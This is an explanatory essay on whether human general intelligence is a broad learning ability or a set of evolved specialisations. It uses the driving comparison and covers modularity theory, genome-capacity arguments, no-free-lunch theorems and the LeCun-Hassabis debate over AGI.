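# Whether general intelligence is like a learned skill such as driving, and what that implies for building it in machines

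## The driving comparison and the two accounts of the mind behind it

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across very many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Driving has become a favourite example in a long dispute about where this ability comes from and how broad it must be. Cars are little more than a century old, so humans did not evolve to drive them, yet a teenager can learn to drive in some tens of hours. Some people conclude that the brain is a general learner whose core method might be simple enough to build into a machine. Others reply that the teenager already has vision, navigation and motor control, which took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, so the driving lessons are only a small part of what it took to produce the skill. Both sides have used the example to forecast how hard it will be to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine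 with about the breadth of human ability.

### The view from the back seat

An early version of the comparison had a more modest purpose. In January 2014, when Google's self-driving cars were in the news, Apprentice, a member of the online forum LessWrong, wrote in *Humans can drive cars* (2014) that people driving cars had always seemed amazing enough. Apprentice recalled sitting behind an adult as a child, moving at frightening speed through a cluttered landscape, and seeing no adequate mechanism for keeping the car on the road. A tiny error would send it off within a couple of seconds. Adults dropped things and bumped into things like everybody else, yet they chatted while driving and didn't crash. The child wondered whether there were magnets in the road.

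Apprentice, by now a driver, had worked out an explanation. The car does need constant small corrections, but a steering wheel is a good tool for making them, even if the driver is a little clumsy. The driver still has to concentrate, and one mistake can be fatal. People can drive "only just barely", since a couple of drinks make driving unsafe but leave a person able to do most ordinary tasks safely. Because magnets weren't the explanation, Apprentice concluded that people are somewhat more capable than the child had supposed. Apprentice hoped to be making a similar mistake about AI, in which case building a safe AGI may not be as impossible as it looks.

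Apprentice later added a note that withdrew most of the support for that last step. Apprentice had meant only to observe that people are sometimes more competent than one expects, not to draw a real analogy between designing AGI and driving or designing cars, and was "not sure what lesson to draw" from the observation. Readers were less cautious and used the example in the comments to argue about walking, tool use, programming and the evolution of the nervous system.

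### Three arguments from one example

At least three arguments start from the fact that people can drive, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing that the conclusion has changed. Apprentice's is the competence argument:

1. Driving at speed looks as if it should be beyond people, who are clumsy and easily distracted.
2. Nearly all the time, they manage it.
3. The impression that a task lies beyond human ability is therefore not very reliable.
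4. Building a safe AGI gives the same impression.

Conclusion: building a safe AGI may be less impossible than it looks.

The people whose ability is in question here are the engineers who would build the machine. Nothing turns on how a brain learns, and the argument would run in the same way with any other feat that looked impossible until somebody did it. (Some commenters thought driving a poor choice of feat, since car designers had fitted the task to people.)

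The learner argument is about the driver's brain, and it usually begins with a number. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it at about 20 hours for a teenager who has never sat behind a wheel. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) sets this figure beside the best driving systems of the day, which needed millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of trials in simulation, and still drove less reliably than a person. Written out, the argument runs:

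1. People who have never driven learn to drive adequately in tens of hours.
2. Cars are too recent for natural selection to have produced any mechanism for driving them.
3. When people quickly master something for which evolution gave them no mechanism, a learning ability that belongs to no single domain must be doing the work.

Conclusion: the brain contains a general learner.

People interested in machine intelligence then infer that if the mind relies on one broad method, engineers may be able to find it and build it. That inference needs its own support, because a general method can still be very intricate.

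The third premise carries most of the load, and it is the one that the inheritance argument attacks:

1. Most of what a driver does is seeing, judging distance and speed, guiding a moving body through space, and guessing what other people are about to do.
2. Evolution had built these abilities, at least in outline, long before there were cars.
3. Driving lessons add only what is left over.

The short time a teenager takes to learn to drive reflects only the part of the skill that isn't inherited, so it is poor evidence that the mind is a general learner. A machine that starts without that inheritance should need far more experience than a teenager does.

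A commenter on *Humans can drive cars* summarized the inheritance argument by saying that driving extends old, deeply embedded neural pathways for motion and merely attaches them to different actuators, the parts that produce movement. Another suspected that the brain is well equipped to move any object under its control, and recalled hearing, without a citation, that the brain comes to map practised hand tools as it maps body parts. Someone partly countered this elsewhere in the thread by noting that people evolved for speeds of perhaps 10 km/h and can sense where their own limbs are but not where a large piece of metal is, yet drivers still park within centimetres of the next car. The inheritance argument alone does not explain what extends the old abilities that far.

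Ilya Sutskever, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and now at SSI, used both lines of thought in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He accepted that a teenager is ready to drive after ten hours, a point he credited to LeCun, whose figure in 2022 was twenty. But he said that human vision is very good very early. He remembered being excited about cars at five and already recognising them well enough for driving, although a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. This suggested to him that evolution might have supplied much of human vision. He thought locomotion was similar, since every ancestor needed to move well. Mathematics and coding, however, hardly existed until recently, so he took human skill at learning them as a sign that people may simply have "better machine learning, period".

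Sutskever's memory of being five is only an anecdote, and recognising a car takes much less skill than judging whether it will pull out. The structure of his answer is more useful. If he is right, driving is weak evidence for a general learner and mathematics is strong evidence, so somebody could drop driving from the argument and keep the conclusion.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses driving differently, as a minimum standard for general intelligence in machines. He argues that a machine with human-level general intelligence should certainly be able to drive, but that a machine can drive without being generally intelligent. This standard leaves open how people acquire the skill.

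### The general learner and the evolved specialist

The learner and inheritance arguments rest on two accounts of the mind. On the general-learner view, people acquire most of their abilities within their lifetime through one broad learning method. Little is built in beyond that method, the rewards that steer it, and a rough layout of the brain. A driver is a general learner who has spent some hours on the road, and a pianist is one who has spent many more at a keyboard.

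The evolved-specialisation view, also called evolved modularity or massive modularity, holds that human abilities rest largely on many mechanisms that natural selection shaped for particular problems, such as recognising faces or keeping one's balance. On this view, none of these mechanisms evolved for driving, but people learn to drive quickly because they can use several that happen to suit the task.

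Most people who use the driving example hold a view somewhere between these two accounts. LeCun's 2022 proposal for a human-like machine, for example, has six modules, including ones for perception, proposing actions and predicting what will happen next. Part of the module that measures discomfort is hard-wired, so training cannot change it. LeCun wants the machine to learn how the world works largely by watching, as he believes babies do when they discover, at around nine months, that unsupported objects fall. The machine would have fixed drives and a fixed division of labour, and would have to learn nearly everything else. Sutskever puts more weight on inheritance for the senses and movement, and on a general method for whatever is new.

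The LessWrong commenters had trouble classifying even walking as an inherited ability. Neither of Apprentice's two children crawled much. The daughter pushed herself along sitting down, and the son jumped about on his knees. Another commenter had watched a dog swim and decided that it was only trying to run, and that the shape of its body turned the running into swimming. This commenter suggested that much of the "instinct" for walking may lie in muscles and bones, where an adaptable nervous system almost always finds it. These anecdotes don't show how infants in general learn to walk, but they suggest that both accounts could be partly right about one skill, if evolution supplies a body that the nervous system learns to use.

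Some of the breadth of human ability may also come from the teachers, rules and tools that people learn from, though neither account makes this central. A new driver gets an instructor, painted lanes, a rule book, and controls that drivers have tested for a century. A person with the same brain who learned alone, without such help, might look much less generally intelligent.

"General" intelligence can mean a large stock of skills or an ability to learn new ones. Sutskever told Patel that the term AGI arose as a reaction to "narrow" AI, such as chess programs that could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else. He added that a human being is not an AGI in the term's current sense, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continuing to learn. The learner argument concerns the ability to learn new skills. A teenager who cannot yet drive, speak Finnish or repair a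 boiler may still be generally intelligent in that sense.

### What the driver brings to the first lesson

Much of the disagreement is about what was in the driver's head before the first lesson, and how it got there. Five terms from machine learning and psychology make the question easier to discuss.

A prior is anything a learner assumes, or is disposed towards, before it sees the data for the task at hand. LeCun's example is a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that snow is slippery and that driving aggressively could cause a skid. A prior can be learned or inborn. The teenager probably learned about snow by slipping on it, while a readiness to see the world as made of solid objects might be inborn.

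Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. If one person drives safely on a motorway after 20 hours of practice and another after 40, the first is twice as sample-efficient at that task. The comparison depends equally on fixing the level of performance and on when the counting begins. Writers on driving seldom specify the level. Sutskever's figure is ten hours, LeCun's is twenty, and an estimate from the LessWrong thread is that almost anyone can be a decent driver after a hundred, but it is unclear whether all three refer to the same standard of driving.

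Pretraining is the broad training a model gets before fine-tuning, in which engineers adapt it to a particular task. Samuel Knoche's essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* applies both terms to people. He says nobody learns to drive in thirty hours, because the lessons fine-tune a learner who has already had roughly two decades of pretraining. Other writers also count evolution as pretraining. If most of the preparation happens in childhood, the hours of lessons understate the learner's experience, but the general-learner view survives because a general learner could have done that earlier learning too. If most of it comes from evolution, the general-learner view is much harder to defend. A teenager does not start from nothing in either case, so pointing this out doesn't help decide between them.

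Transfer occurs when learning one task helps with another. A cyclist who already looks over one shoulder before changing lanes has one less habit to learn when driving a car. Transfer can also fail where one would expect it. One LessWrong commenter who could work a motorcycle's hand clutch found that the skill did not carry over at all to a foot clutch. This is a single report, but it suggests that the rider had learned something closer to a hand movement than to an understanding of clutches.

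A world model is a learned internal simulation that predicts what will follow from an action. A driver nearing a junction slows down in case another car fails to stop at its sign, which means predicting an event that may never happen. A useful model also leaves out irrelevant detail. In Meta AI's example, a driver must anticipate the surrounding cars but need not predict the position of each leaf on the trees beside the road. According to LeCun, the background knowledge in such models may explain how people can learn to drive in 20 hours, and training machines to acquire such models was arguably the main challenge for AI over the coming decades.

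### A test for arguments by analogy

The competence argument is an explicit argument by analogy, from driving to building AGI. The learner argument becomes one too when anyone extends it from the teenager's brain to a machine. Philosophers have developed ways to check such arguments without taking a view about brains.

Dedre Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument from analogy: a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T also has Q or something similar. The conclusion does not usually follow with certainty, and even many resemblances do not guarantee a good argument. The philosopher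 Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Yet the fact that swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed writing the source and target of an analogy in two columns. Reading across shows their similarities and differences, and reading down the source column shows which of its features lead to others. Hesse wanted any feature inferred about the target to be causally connected to the known similarities, and she rejected an analogy once the target was known to lack something essential to that connection. For example, physicists had long reasoned about heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid. The quantity of a fluid stays the same as it flows, and Hesse held that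 the analogy became unacceptable when physicists found that this isn't true of heat.

Her causal condition is probably too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and laboratory electricity, and predicted a thirteenth, that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve and the thirteenth, but his argument was still good. Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, therefore requires only a clear relationship in the source between the known similarities and the inferred feature, and some reason to think the same relationship could hold in the target. The relationship may be causal, but a mathematical proof or a strong statistical regularity is also enough.

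In his review of Bartha's book, Kenny Easwaran explains that some features of an analogy are critical to the relationship and others are secondary. The conclusion is plausible if the two cases share at least one critical feature and do not, as far as anyone knows, differ in any other critical feature. Secondary features only make the analogy stronger or weaker. Easwaran worried for much of the book that this test asks too little, though the argument of Bartha's eighth chapter largely reassured him. The low bar is also less of a problem because "plausible" means only worth investigating, and an analogy can seldom establish more than that. In the eighteenth century Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets, including Mars, because they circle the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does. The argument weakened when astronomers found no liquid water on Mars, and recovered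 somewhat with evidence that Mars had water billions of years ago. It never established that there was life on Mars, but it helped people decide what to look for.

For a reader without the philosophical apparatus, the test comes down to four steps:

1. Say exactly which feature the argument infers.
2. List the known likenesses, the known differences and the unknowns.
3. Ask which of the entries help to produce the feature in the source.
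4. See whether the target has those. If it lacks one, the argument fails as it stands. If nobody knows, that entry is the thing to investigate.

One line of the driving comparison shows how the procedure works. The source is a teenager, the target is a machine, and the inferred feature is the ability to learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. The line is "knows before the first lesson that snow is slippery". The teenager knows this, and the knowledge plausibly helps to keep the hours down, since a learner without it would have to acquire it during practice. That makes the line relevant, whereas "has a favourite colour" would be irrelevant. Whether the machine has the knowledge depends on its training. A system trained only on dry roads lacks it, so the line records a difference. A system first trained on a great deal of video and text may have it, but may or may not be able to use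 it when braking, so the line stays unknown until someone tests the system on an icy road.

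## Theoretical arguments for a general learner and for evolved specialisation

Much of the dispute about what a teenager brings to the first driving lesson has been theoretical. People have asked what kind of mind natural selection was likely to produce, how much of that mind would fit in a genome, and whether a completely general learner is possible.

### Why natural selection might favour specialists

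Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, made the best-known case for evolved specialisation. *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (Chiappe and MacDonald, 2003) explains one of their arguments, which is that a general learner faces too many possibilities. An animal could do an unlimited number of things at any moment, and a learner with no built-in assumptions cannot tell which are worth trying. Ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion sequences. A blank learner also could not tell when it had succeeded, since it would have no reason to prefer being fed to being hungry. A mechanism that evolved for one problem avoids the "combinatorial explosion" of possible actions by considering only a few.

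Cosmides and Tooby also argue from natural selection that complex adaptations can only build up in response to conditions that recur over many generations, and that a mechanism suited to one recurring problem will beat an all-purpose one. In their view, generalists "achieve generality only at the price of broad ineptitude".

The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a strong version of this view, massive modularity, in *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection*. The body has no all-purpose sense organ and no single organ that does the work of both heart and liver, so he expects the mind to have separate mechanisms for estimating numbers, predicting the effects of a collision and working out what other people are thinking. He also argues that some things cannot be learned without substantial assumptions about the domain. His main example is language, because children master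 grammar from evidence that seems too thin to determine it. Similarly, he argues that an animal could not learn a general goal such as "promote fitness", because many things that promote it have effects too subtle for one individual to notice in a lifetime.

Carruthers defines a module as a separable part of the mind that has its own function and works without using most of the information held elsewhere in the mind. Modules can share parts, and many may be untidy combinations of older ones. Most are also learning systems. A desert ant learns the distance and direction of its food, using a calculation that would not help with learning English. Massive modularity is therefore compatible with people learning a great deal. Carruthers says the real issue is whether natural selection shaped many learning mechanisms for different domains.

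If he is right, a new driver already has good mechanisms for reasoning about collisions and other people's intentions. But no module evolved to combine them at a roundabout, so the theory must also explain how people do that.

Chiappe and MacDonald agree that people could not have evolved as nothing but general problem-solvers, but they think evolved motives are enough to prevent the combinatorial explosion. A hungry child wants food and feels better after eating, so the child can tell which attempts worked. Those attempts might include crying, copying somebody, stumbling on a trick or making a plan. Once the motive exists, selection can favour any method that satisfies it, including a very general one.

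They also doubt that selection responds only to fixed problems, because unpredictability can itself be a lasting feature of an environment. Over the past million years, Europe's climate swung irregularly between conditions that produced dense forest and cold steppe, sometimes within decades. Ravens, which live in places as different as the Arctic and cities, show what selection for flexibility might produce. When the biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, some ravens pulled up a length of string with the beak, held it down with a foot and repeated this until they reached the meat. Grabbing with beak and foot may be innate, but the sequence was new, and Heinrich reported that it appeared suddenly rather than through gradual trial and error.

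The combinatorial argument is a good one against a mind with no goals or assumptions, but the general-learner view already includes rewards and a rough layout. The argument does not show how many more mechanisms a learner needs.

The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further than Carruthers and rejects the concept of general intelligence as meaningless. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, a letter from the time of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, he defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and infers that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He says nobody should care whether the best autonomous driver would also make a good babysitter. He is right that a clever move towards one goal can be a stupid one towards another. But many goals don't require many mechanisms, just as a person doesn't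 need a different pair of legs for each destination. Pinker also conceded that large neural networks had refuted his intuitions about what such systems could do.

### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the classic account of modules in 1983, but he did not think they made up the whole mind. His modules are fast, automatic and "encapsulated", which means that knowledge elsewhere in the mind doesn't affect them. For example, some towns have painted pedestrian crossings that look like blocks floating above the road, and drivers still see blocks even when they know the crossing is flat.

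Fodor meant this account for input systems such as vision. He thought forming beliefs and making plans worked differently, because anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant. A driver choosing a route may consider a football fixture, a friend's remark about roadworks and the school holidays. An encapsulated mechanism could not draw on all of that. Fodor also thought nobody had any idea how a computational process could, since searching everything one knows would take far too long. He concluded that this central part of the mind was not modular and that psychologists had little prospect of explaining it computationally.

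Carruthers argues in the opposite direction. He holds that the mind works by computation and that unencapsulated computation would take impossibly long, so the mind must be wholly or largely modular. According to Carruthers, Fodor accepts both premises and the logic but thinks there are independent reasons to reject the conclusion. Carruthers replies that those reasons treat scientific inquiry, which is social and public, as a model of individual thought. His objection is fair, though the driver's choice of route raises the same difficulty on a small scale.

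Carruthers accepts that people combine ideas from different domains at will, and he suggests that the language faculty, itself a module, joins the outputs of the others. Part of his evidence comes from experiments in rectangular rooms. Researchers show a rat food in one corner, disorient it and put it back. The rat then searches that corner and the diagonally opposite one equally often, even when a heavily patterned or scented wall could be used to distinguish them. Children under about six do the same even when one wall is brightly coloured. Adults also do this while repeating speech aloud as they hear it, but not while copying a complex rhythm.

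The adult result suggests that combining geometry with colour may depend on language. But a language faculty that can combine the outputs of any two modules already performs part of the function people expect of a general mechanism. Carruthers admits that he still has to explain how people reason with the combined thoughts. His claim that nearly everybody in AI assumed modularity is also outdated. It was reasonable in the early 2000s, before engineers had much success with single large networks trained by one broad method.

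### The universal learning hypothesis

In 2015 Jacob Cannell proposed the universal learning hypothesis, a version of the general-learner view that is close to the reverse of massive modularity. It holds that people are born with a general learning system and a small library of simple circuits, and that they learn everything else of importance, including how to recognise faces, plan movements, speak and reason. More formally, a universal learning machine starts with a prior over possible programs, an initial measure of what is good, and an algorithm that keeps revising its own program in the light of experience. Taste is one of Cannell's examples. Infants start with basic detectors and a few simple likes, and years of feedback from digestion and mood refine these until some adults enjoy coffee and beer.

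The two hypotheses lead to different expectations:

| Question | Evolved modularity | Universal learning |
|---|---|---|
| Why does one brain region handle vision? | Its innate circuitry suits vision | It receives visual signals and learns from them |
| What happens if it receives another kind of signal? | It should cope badly | It should largely learn the new job |
| Where do biases in reasoning come from? | Many are innate | Most reflect what a person has or hasn't learned |
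| What would AGI require? | Many separately engineered mechanisms | A good learning method, enough computing power and suitable experience |

Cannell put much weight on the second row, especially the surgically rewired ferrets. He also pointed out that some popular evidence fits both views. Damage to one region may leave a person unable to recognise faces, but that would happen whether the circuitry was innate or learned. Finding something that people never manage to learn does not rule out a general learner either, just as an old computer is still general-purpose even if it would need centuries to finish a program.

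A critic asked why brain regions have much the same layout in different people, and even in different species, if learning produces them. Cannell answered that much of this could be due to where inputs reach the brain. The primary visual cortex, for example, is where signals from the eyes arrive. The critic also pointed to mammals that can do complicated things soon after birth, which the location of inputs does not explain. A colt, for example, walks within hours. Cannell could attribute these abilities to the innate library, but it would then have to be fairly large in those species.

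Both hypotheses can accommodate a wide range of evidence. Carruthers regards evidence that the developing cortex is adaptable as irrelevant, because he never claimed that modules are complete at birth. Cannell allows for innate circuits, complicated rewards and a useful initial layout, and says that any practical learner needs good priors. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many separate learning mechanisms people have and how many assumptions about its domain are built into each one.

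### General ability on old parts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, takes a position between the two. He thinks people have a real general ability, judged by comparison with chimpanzees rather than with a perfectly general intelligence. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a person can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure. Humans were never selected for building skyscrapers or space probes, so Yudkowsky infers that natural selection improved something that many tasks have in common.

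He thinks this general ability runs on parts that evolved for other purposes. Programmers have to use visual and auditory cortices adapted to life on the savanna, which he thinks is one reason people program so badly. He also doesn't expect any mind to be good at everything. For example, no intelligence that fits in the physical universe could work out a long random string from the output of a secure scrambling function.

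Yudkowsky uses driving to show how a single ability can cover tasks that look different. A machine that can drive blue cars can also drive red ones unless its designers add something to stop it, because the two tasks need almost exactly the same mental work. He suspects that people generally underestimate such overlaps. A ship's captain and a smith, for example, both control movements in real time and correct their errors, though their work seems to have little in common. But he also notes that a machine reached a superhuman level at Go without general intelligence, which some people had expected it to need. So the claim that driving shares most of its mental work with walking, or with chess, needs evidence about the tasks themselves.

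Even if people have a general ability, it could work in different ways. The LessWrong essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* distinguishes two. General intelligence is compact if one efficient method, not assembled from narrower ones, works across the problems the real world presents. It is an ensemble if it consists of many narrow methods and some way of choosing, combining or generating them. Somebody who gets better at predicting traffic should also get better at prediction in other domains if general intelligence is compact, but may improve only at traffic if it is an ensemble.

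The essay leans towards an ensemble in the human case, partly because of how babies see faces. At six months they tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they do better with human ones. The essay treats this as evidence against a fully general method of perception. A general learner could equally show the same change after several more months of looking mainly at people.

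A commenter objected that the essay had merged two kinds of ensemble. One mind might have a fixed set of specialised processes and be nearly helpless outside them, while another might build new ones whenever it met a new kind of task. The author replied that the essay had mostly meant the second kind, which seems to describe a learner driver well. After enough practice people change gear without thinking. This doesn't help them play the piano, but they could have spent those hours learning the piano instead. Finished skills that don't transfer are therefore weak evidence against a general learner. It would be stronger evidence if a person who had learned many skills were no quicker at learning the next one.

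### How much fits in a genome

The genome argument seems to offer a way to measure how much evolution could have supplied. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons.

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculates how much information it would take to list every connection in the human brain. He assumes 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the whole list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits (about 460 terabytes), roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. With 150 trillion synapses, the ratio rises above 900,000. Even at one bit per synapse, 100 trillion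 synapses would need nearly 17,000 times the genome's capacity, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

A small animal's genome is large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection needs 302², or about 91,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits.

The human genome therefore cannot contain a list of the brain's connections. But a short rule can produce a large structure, so the brain need not start out nearly blank. Zador's simplest example is to connect every neuron to its four nearest neighbours, which specifies a grid of any size. Another is to state the rules of Go and ask for the network that plays it best. The genome's 0.75 gigabytes is also a lot of room for instructions. If only 1% of the genome concerned the brain, that would still be 7.5 megabytes,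 or about a dozen novels in plain text.

The same point weakens Cannell's claim that, in terms of information, 99.999% of the adult mind comes from culture. The arithmetic about synapses gives a similar share for everything outside the genome. But the genome's small share of the information doesn't show that it has little influence, just as a recipe can shape a cake while being far shorter than a description of where every crumb ended up.

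Zador concludes that animals rely heavily on innate wiring rules that learning builds on. Newborn babies can already tell faces apart, but they have to learn whose face is whose. He compares two imaginary species that reach the same adult performance. One starts at 98% of it, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. All else being equal, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive the month. If the environment changes quickly, however, the species that learns more may perform better as adults. Zador also suspects that the limited space in the genome, which he calls the genomic bottleneck, favours wiring rules that work in many parts of the brain. Visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring, which is roughly what Cannell would expect too.

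In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador and three colleagues tested whether a compressed description could produce a working skill. They used a small artificial network as the "genome" and a much larger one as the "brain". They gave every neuron in the large network a binary label, and the small network used the labels of two neurons to compute the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, rebuilt the large network from that imperfect copy, and repeated the cycle.

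The large network had about 600,000 adjustable values and the small one about 2,000, a 322-fold compression. Before any further training, the large network recognised 94% of handwritten digits, compared with about 98% for ordinary training from random connections and 10% for guessing. At 1,038-fold compression, it still recognised 79%. On a harder set of colour photographs, a network compressed 92-fold started at 76%, compared with 89% after full training.

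These networks started from a better point but improved only at the ordinary rate. The network built for digits had no advantage with pictures of clothing, and learned them slightly more slowly than a network that started from random connections. In the photograph experiment, the first layers helped with a new task, reading house numbers, but the last layers slowed learning. The experiment is good evidence that a small code can specify a skill, but weaker evidence that it can specify a talent for learning. It also used far less compression than the brain would need.

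A genome could also help a learner by specifying what to learn and when. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs Convergent Research, argues for this in Patel's December 2025 interview *Adam Marblestone*. A loss function is the measure of error that a learning system is trained to reduce. Engineers usually prefer simple ones, such as how badly a model predicted the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution produced many complicated ones, which switch on in different parts of the brain at different ages and form a curriculum.

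He draws on the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The steering subsystem has its own crude senses and innate reactions. It might make a person flinch at something small, dark and fast. Part of the learning subsystem then learns to predict the flinch from whatever else the person knows, until the mere word "spider" can set it off. The genome needs no entry for the word, only a rough detector and a way of attaching learned ideas to it. Patel compared such a reward to one line of computer code and suggested that a thousand lines would take up little space. (He gave the size of the genome as 3 gigabytes, which counts a full byte for each base pair instead of 2 bits.)

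Marblestone's evidence comes from surveys of cell types, mainly in mice. The regions he assigns to steering have many more unusual kinds of cell than the cortex does, as one might expect if they contain many special-purpose circuits. But he says nobody knows how most of these cells connect or what they do. If he is right, Cannell could be largely correct about the cortex and the evolutionary psychologists largely correct about what steers it. A new driver would then learn about lorries through a general learning method, trained partly by an evolved reaction to fast-approaching objects.

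### No free lunch and universal intelligence

People who argue for evolved specialisation often cite the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert published a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search and optimisation in 1997. Roughly, no method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem, with all problems counted equally.

For example, suppose a driver wants to know which of four roads are slippery and has checked three. There are 16 possible patterns of slippery and dry roads, and two of them fit what the driver has found, one with the fourth road slippery and one with it dry. If all 16 patterns are equally likely, guessing that the fourth road matches most of the others is right half the time, and so is guessing the opposite. Checking the first three roads doesn't help the driver predict the fourth, because under this assumption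 the condition of one road is unrelated to the condition of the others.

If three real roads are icy, the fourth is more likely to be icy too. The theorem for search holds exactly only if shuffling the possible solutions would leave the probabilities of the different problems unchanged, and the real world doesn't meet that condition. So every successful learner must make some assumptions that suit its world, and Zador is right that every learner would do badly on some kind of data. This rules out a learner with no prior, but it doesn't show that the assumptions must be numerous or specific to a domain. For example, the assumption that nearby places tend to have similar weather helps with roads, crops and picnics. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 LessWrong post that is sceptical of general intelligence, similarly concedes that nobody needs a mind that does well in all environments,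 only in most.

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure in 2007 that covers all computable environments without counting them equally. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and calculate it as follows:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent and E is the set of computable environments. V, which never exceeds 1, is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Because simple environments count for more, the no-free-lunch average does not apply, and some agents score higher than others.

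Legg and Hutter called this quantity universal intelligence. It defines breadth without using people as the standard, and it allows breadth to come in degrees. But nobody can use it to find out how general people are, because no procedure can calculate K for every environment. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure the programs. The 2014 post suggests that people would rank low on such a scale, since they would be hopeless at predicting a random complicated program. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict one. A low absolute score would therefore be little evidence of how people compare with other finite minds.

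### LeCun and Hassabis

These ideas reached a wider audience in December 2025, when Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence. As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people are highly specialised and that their generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they have too little memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

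Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he argued that brains are approximate Turing machines, able in principle to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also impressed that people had invented chess and 747s with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

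LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), in which they deny that people are general in either sense. They argue that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't see the problems they can't handle.

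Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims. Human intelligence is specialised if people learn some kinds of task far more easily than others. It is general if they can learn a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. It would be universal if they could learn every computable task. Chess suggests that people are both specialised and general, since they play it badly compared with machines but can learn it without having evolved for it. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't help much here, because a laptop with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. What a mind can learn from a realistic amount of experience matters much more.

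Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument is that a system with finite energy does better to concentrate on a finite set of tasks, since dividing its energy among infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This follows only if the tasks have nothing in common. A driver does not divide a fixed amount of energy between left turns and right turns, because most of what helps with one helps with the other. They do acknowledge that learning related tasks together can help, and that learning conflicting ones together can hurt.

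*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates why the effort of building a mind matters with a toy model that scores social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100 and multiplies the scores to get the mind's power. A balanced mind scoring 10, 10 and 10 has a power of 1,000, while a lopsided one scoring 100, 5 and 5 has 2,500. The lopsided mind is the better choice if both take the same effort to build, but the result depends on that assumption. One commenter observed that people had moved into hundreds or thousands of specialities, such as chemical engineering, before evolution produced a specialist for any of them. That would be odd if a broad mind were always a poor way to get a specialist.

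Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. Such a system could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Although they reject generality, this goal is broad and close to what many people mean by a general learner. Their practical objection to AGI is mostly about design, since they expect specialised systems to beat a single all-purpose one.

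In 2019, Zador also called the term AGI misleading. He thought people wanted such a machine to have abilities so close to human ones that only something with a brain-like structure could provide them. Five years later he told Middlebrooks (2024) that transformers, the networks behind most large language models, were almost a counter-example to the successes of AI inspired by neuroscience, because they look very little like anything he expects to find in the brain. The success of transformers weakens his earlier claim that machines need a brain-like structure, but it doesn't affect his argument about animals.

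### Having a skill and being quick to learn one

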